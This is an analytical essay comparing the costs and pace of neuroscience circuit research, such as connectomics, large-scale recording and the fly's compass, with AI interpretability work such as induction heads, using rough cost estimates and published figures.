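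The US government began a $100 million effort in 2016 to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (Zimmer, 2025, The New York Times). More than 150 researchers took part, according to GeekWire. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a map of 523 million connections between 200,000 cells. That is $500 per cell, although the project also recorded the living mouse's brain activity and developed new methods.

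A map of the whole mouse brain would cost far more. A 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, was $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors (cited in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a cheaper method, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells. The total is then $8 billion to $22 billion.

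These figures may already be too high. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that newer software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging for pieces of mammalian brain around a cubic millimetre in size. If that held for the whole mouse brain, the map would cost less than $2 billion.

### How many neurons researchers can record

*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) argued that the pace had since increased, and suggested doubling times of 3.5 years for electrodes and two years for imaging. Stevenson then reran the analysis and got somewhat longer doubling times.

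The largest imaging experiments have grown from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million in mouse cortex, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Capacity, which counts both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, rose about a hundredfold, doubling roughly every two and a half years. A mouse has more than 70 million neurons, so recording all of them would take about six more doublings. That would take 12 years at one doubling every two years, or 43 years at one every seven. Physical limits may prevent recording them all. Imaging on this scale is also too slow to catch individual impulses in many kinds of neuron.

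Electrodes record the impulses but reach fewer cells. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (July 2026), Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues describe a probe with 1,536 recording channels, four times as many as its predecessor. They used two at once to record from more than 20 brain regions in mice.

The International Brain Laboratory shows how much money, labour and time broad coverage of the brain takes. In *Virtual brain lab brings together leading neuroscientists across the world*, Wellcome announced that it and the Simons Foundation would fund a £10 million collaboration of 21 research groups, which would all study one behaviour in mice with the same equipment and methods. Work began in 2017, and the main result came out in September 2025.

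For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. On some trials there was no pattern, but the mice could still do better than chance by remembering which side had been more common lately, and they got 58.7 per cent of these trials right. The team inserted 699 probes across 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 separate signals, many of which mixed several neurons. Only 75,708 met the team's standard for a single neuron, about 0.1 per cent of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

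Signals about the pattern appeared in the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in V1 after about 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to reward appeared almost everywhere. Only about 0.5 per cent of neurons tracked which side the pattern was on after the team controlled for the mouse's choice and other factors, though the probes may have missed many neurons that respond to that part of the screen.

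The map shows where information is present, but not how the mouse uses it to decide. Meshulam and colleagues note that earlier experimenters sometimes silenced regions that seemed to take part in decisions and saw little change in behaviour. The £10 million works out at about £130 per well-isolated neuron, although that was the starting budget and it also paid for software and theory. By comparison, a researcher can record all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL on a passage of text within seconds.

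### What interpretability has spent

Nobody keeps a reliable count of interpretability researchers. By one rough estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Interpretability is only one branch of that work, though the estimate may miss people who study the insides of networks but don't call it safety research. If the field had 200 to 400 researchers, each costing $300,000 to $500,000 a year, it would spend $60 million to $200 million a year on staff. Those inputs are guesses, but even the upper figure is below the BRAIN Initiative's lowest recent annual budget, and BRAIN is only one source of neuroscience funding.

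Investors have begun to put larger sums into interpretability. The startup Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* puts the total raised at $209 million. Goodfire has not necessarily spent this money, and not all of it will go to explaining networks, since the company also works on retraining them.

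Computing is cheap for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it takes to train a replacement model. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100 chip, that training would cost about $630 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and $11,500 for the 9-billion version. Work on commercial models must cost much more, but companies rarely publish the figures.

### A rough price for two circuits

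The induction head and the fly's compass are a reasonable pair for a cost comparison, because in both cases researchers identified a small circuit and then intervened on it. The teams didn't publish their costs, so any comparison rests on assumptions.

If two laboratories each worked on the fly for three years at $0.6 million a year, the research cost $3.6 million. The yearly figure is the median for a standard BRAIN grant to a small team, according to Bader and colleagues. A lower estimate is $1.3 million, based on the average of $440,000 for each of the three main papers from 2015 to 2017. Neither estimate includes the earlier theory or the development of the proteins that made the neurons glow and respond to light.

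Suppose five researchers worked on induction heads for a year and used $100,000 of computing. If each researcher cost $500,000, including overheads, the total would be $2.6 million. At $200,000 each, which is closer to what a university would pay, it would be $1.1 million.

The largest model that Olsson and colleagues examined had 13 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. With an assumed 300 billion tokens, that is

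6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 16,000 hours, which would cost $49,000 at $3 an hour. The table includes an allowance of $500,000 because the team trained many models and chips were slower at the time. The last row instead adds $30 million, an assumed price for training a commercial model.

| What the induction-head estimate includes | Total | Fly's cost divided by this total |
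|---|---|---|
| Researchers at $200,000 each, and computing | $1.1 million | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| Researchers at $500,000 each, and computing | $2.6 million | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Researchers at $500,000, computing, and training the models studied | $3.1 million | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Researchers at $500,000, computing, and training a commercial model | $32.6 million | 0.04 to 0.11 |

The induction-head work and the fly work cost about the same, to within a factor of three, if the cost of training the commercial model is left out. Salaries affect this comparison more than the price of experiments does. Including the cost of training the other models studied makes little difference, but including a single commercial model would make the induction-head work look at least nine times as expensive as the fly work.

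It isn't obvious that the cost of training the model should count toward interpretability, since the company would have trained it anyway. Neuroscience has a similar shared cost in the connectome. At $100 per neuron, mapping the fly's brain of more than 125,000 neurons would cost at least $12.5 million. Adding this would make the work on the fly's compass five or six times as expensive as the work on induction heads at the higher salary. A model and a connectome both serve many other studies, so a fair comparison has to include both costs or neither.

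The estimate therefore gives little support to the claim that access yields more insight per dollar, at least for a first discovery. Access more clearly lowers the cost of follow-up experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt challenged the claims about induction heads, they could run their ablations on 12 existing models. To check the findings about the fly's compass, a laboratory needs the right strain of fly, a suitable microscope and people who can operate on an insect's head.

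### Other reasons for the speed

Some of interpretability's speed comes from ideas that neuroscientists had already worked out. Ablation comes from lesion studies, sparse autoencoders from sparse coding, and linear probes from the decoding of brain scans. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives another example, methods for comparing how whole populations of neurons represent things, and notes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools unintentionally. This saved interpretability researchers years of work on methods. But, as with curve detectors, borrowing better explains why they had good questions early on than how fast they got answers.

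Young fields also tend to make the easy discoveries first. Neuroscience started fast in vision too. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a largely correct wiring scheme for orientation cells three years after first reporting them. The Circuits team took about as long to explain curve detectors, but by then it had also tested its explanation.

Design is harder to separate from access. *Understanding Large Language Models* uses three levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Engineers know a language model's hardware, the program that runs it and its training goal, but not the procedures it has learned, which interpretability researchers try to find. Neuroscientists start with much less, because even with a perfect connectome they would still have to work out the equations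 that each cell follows.

Researchers with full access to a designed system can still fail to understand it if they use the wrong methods, as Jonas and Kording found with the microprocessor. Research on the fly's compass sped up once scientists could record and control its neurons, even though the fly itself had not changed. So access has an effect of its own, but that effect is probably larger when researchers already know the system's basic rules.

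AI is the newest cause of interpretability's faster progress. Agents wrote and tested descriptions of neurons in 2026, and they can run a whole interpretability experiment because every step happens on a computer. They came too late to explain the work on curve detectors or induction heads. AI is speeding up neuroscience too. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the latest tracing software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier versions. But people still have to train the mice and insert the probes, so agents will probably help interpretability more.

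### What slows interpretability down

Interpretability is also a small, young field, which could hide some of the benefit of access. Its researchers have had little time to settle on standards. A larger, older field might have noticed sooner that the standard autoencoder scores were poor measures of whether features were useful, though neuroscientists have been arguing over units and methods for much longer.

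Interpretability researchers also have to keep starting again, because a dictionary of features trained on one model does not work on its successor. Each new model needs more computing and more reading, though some findings, such as induction heads, carry over. Neuroscientists rarely have to start again, because the animals they study hardly change.

New models can't account for all the difficulty, because researchers can keep studying an old one. InceptionV1 has not changed since 2014, yet Cammarata was still revising his account of its neurons in 2026. If researchers needed only access and a model that stayed the same, the oldest networks should be almost fully explained by now.

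### How neuroscientists judge the pace

John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, told researchers in a message about budget cuts that they had made progress "at speeds I could have never imagined" (Ngai, 2024). Later that year, in *BRAIN @ 10*, he praised the new tools for recording and mapping circuits but conceded that "we still do not understand the brain's underlying computational logic" (Ngai, 2024). The two statements are compatible because the fastest progress has been in tools and data. Ngai had a budget to defend, so his admission is stronger evidence than his praise.

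In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, published in The Transmitter, a neuroscientist argues that interpretability can draw on neuroscience's "many-decades' head start", since experience with tangled biological networks could help people check how artificial ones work. The neuroscientist is less confident about what the field can offer on safety, because scientists know little about why people cope so well with unfamiliar situations or how they balance competing goals.

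*Trading places* is more pessimistic about both fields. It says that neuroscience has become more concerned with prediction and machine learning with explanation. Prediction alone can mislead. For example, a program might use side effects such as headaches to predict how well the drug L-DOPA will relieve a patient's Parkinson's symptoms, but treating the headaches would not change the relief. Researchers have to intervene to find the cause.

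But the essay cites mathematical results suggesting that interventions may not be enough, however easy they are. In the worst case, the number of ablations needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of neurons to switch off, too many for any computer to test. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case, as the small addition networks were. But interventions can also mislead, as they did with the microprocessor. The Transmitter's essay says neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their tools can fail on even modestly complex circuits, and that they keep using them largely because nobody has devised anything better.
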